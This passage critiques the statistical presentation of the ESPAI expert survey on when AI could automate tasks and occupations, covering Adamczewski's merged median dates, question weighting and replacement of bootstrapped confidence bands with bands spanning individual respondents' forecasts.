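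The merged 80% date of 2103 is earlier than the 80% date for either question on its own because it comes from taking the median rather than averaging probabilities. Averaging would give a pooled probability of only 65% by 2110, from 80% for tasks and 50% for occupations. Taking the median also makes the 20% date about eleven years later than averaging would. Pooling the questions accounts for most of the difference between 2047 and 2073, while taking the median accounts for most of the change in the tails.

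Of the seven citing articles in which Adamczewski found either date, six gave only the date for tasks and one gave both. He argues for merging the dates because a single headline figure will spread whatever the researchers do, and offering two lets readers choose the one that fits their preconceptions. He also notes that the published HLMI date already merges answers from people who named years and people who gave probabilities, although the two sets of answers differ by a factor of two. Anyone who objects to merging on principle should therefore want four dates rather than two.

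That last argument is a little weaker than it looks. A date and a probability can describe the same belief about the same event, so a difference between the two formats has to be a measurement problem, and averaging is a reasonable response. But respondents may see automating tasks and automating occupations as different events. Grace and colleagues call the relationship between the two debatable in their preprint, and only the task question includes the assumption that science continues undisrupted. If respondents did have two events in mind, the averaged date of 2073 is not a forecast for either.

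Choosing the weights is also difficult. Weighting each question equally and weighting each respondent equally both seem neutral, but they give different results because 69% of the answers were about tasks. In the rough estimate above, weighting respondents equally instead of questions would move the merged 50% date from about 2080 to about 2067. A survey that merged its questions would have to keep the same weights in every round, or a change in how many people received each question could look like a change of opinion.

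The separate dates aren't trustworthy forecasts either, since HLMI seems to imply FAOL and yet gets the earlier date. The merged date is a useful short answer for readers who will remember only one number, but both original dates should appear beside it because the gap between them is one of the survey's most informative results. Portfolio's report on the latest round still gives the two dates separately.

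Adamczewski prefers not to publish a single year. He summarizes the results by saying that surveyed experts think full automation is unlikely (20%) to be feasible by 2048 but probably (80%) will be by 2103. For an even simpler summary, he suggests saying that it will most likely become feasible between those years. This omits the 20% chance that it becomes feasible before 2048, which may matter most to someone making plans now.

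### The band around the curve

The shaded band in ESPAI's published charts is a bootstrapped 95% confidence interval for the average curve. The researchers draw a new sample of the same size from the actual respondents, in which some people appear several times and others not at all, and recompute the average curve. They repeat this many times and shade the range that contains 95% of the results.

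About 850 people gave a probability of HLMI within 20 years, and their mean answer was 34.7%. From the spread of their answers, the 95% confidence interval for the mean should run from roughly 32% to 37%. The range of opinion was about fourteen times as wide, with the middle 70% of answers running from 4% to 75%. Even as a measure of error in the mean, the confidence interval is too narrow, because it doesn't allow for the wording of the question or for differences between people who responded and people who didn't.

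Adamczewski replaced it with a band that covers the middle half of the individual curves. For 2048, where the merged median is 20%, the band runs from 1% to 60%, so a quarter of respondents put the probability below 1% and another quarter put it above 60%. By 2103 the band runs from 25% to 100%. He also tried a band covering 95% of the individual curves, but it filled almost the whole chart.

Adamczewski is more confident in this change than in any of his others, and it would improve the charts however the analyst combines the curves. On the merged chart, though, part of the band's width comes from differences between the questions. Two researchers with identical beliefs could be at opposite edges of the band because they received different forms.
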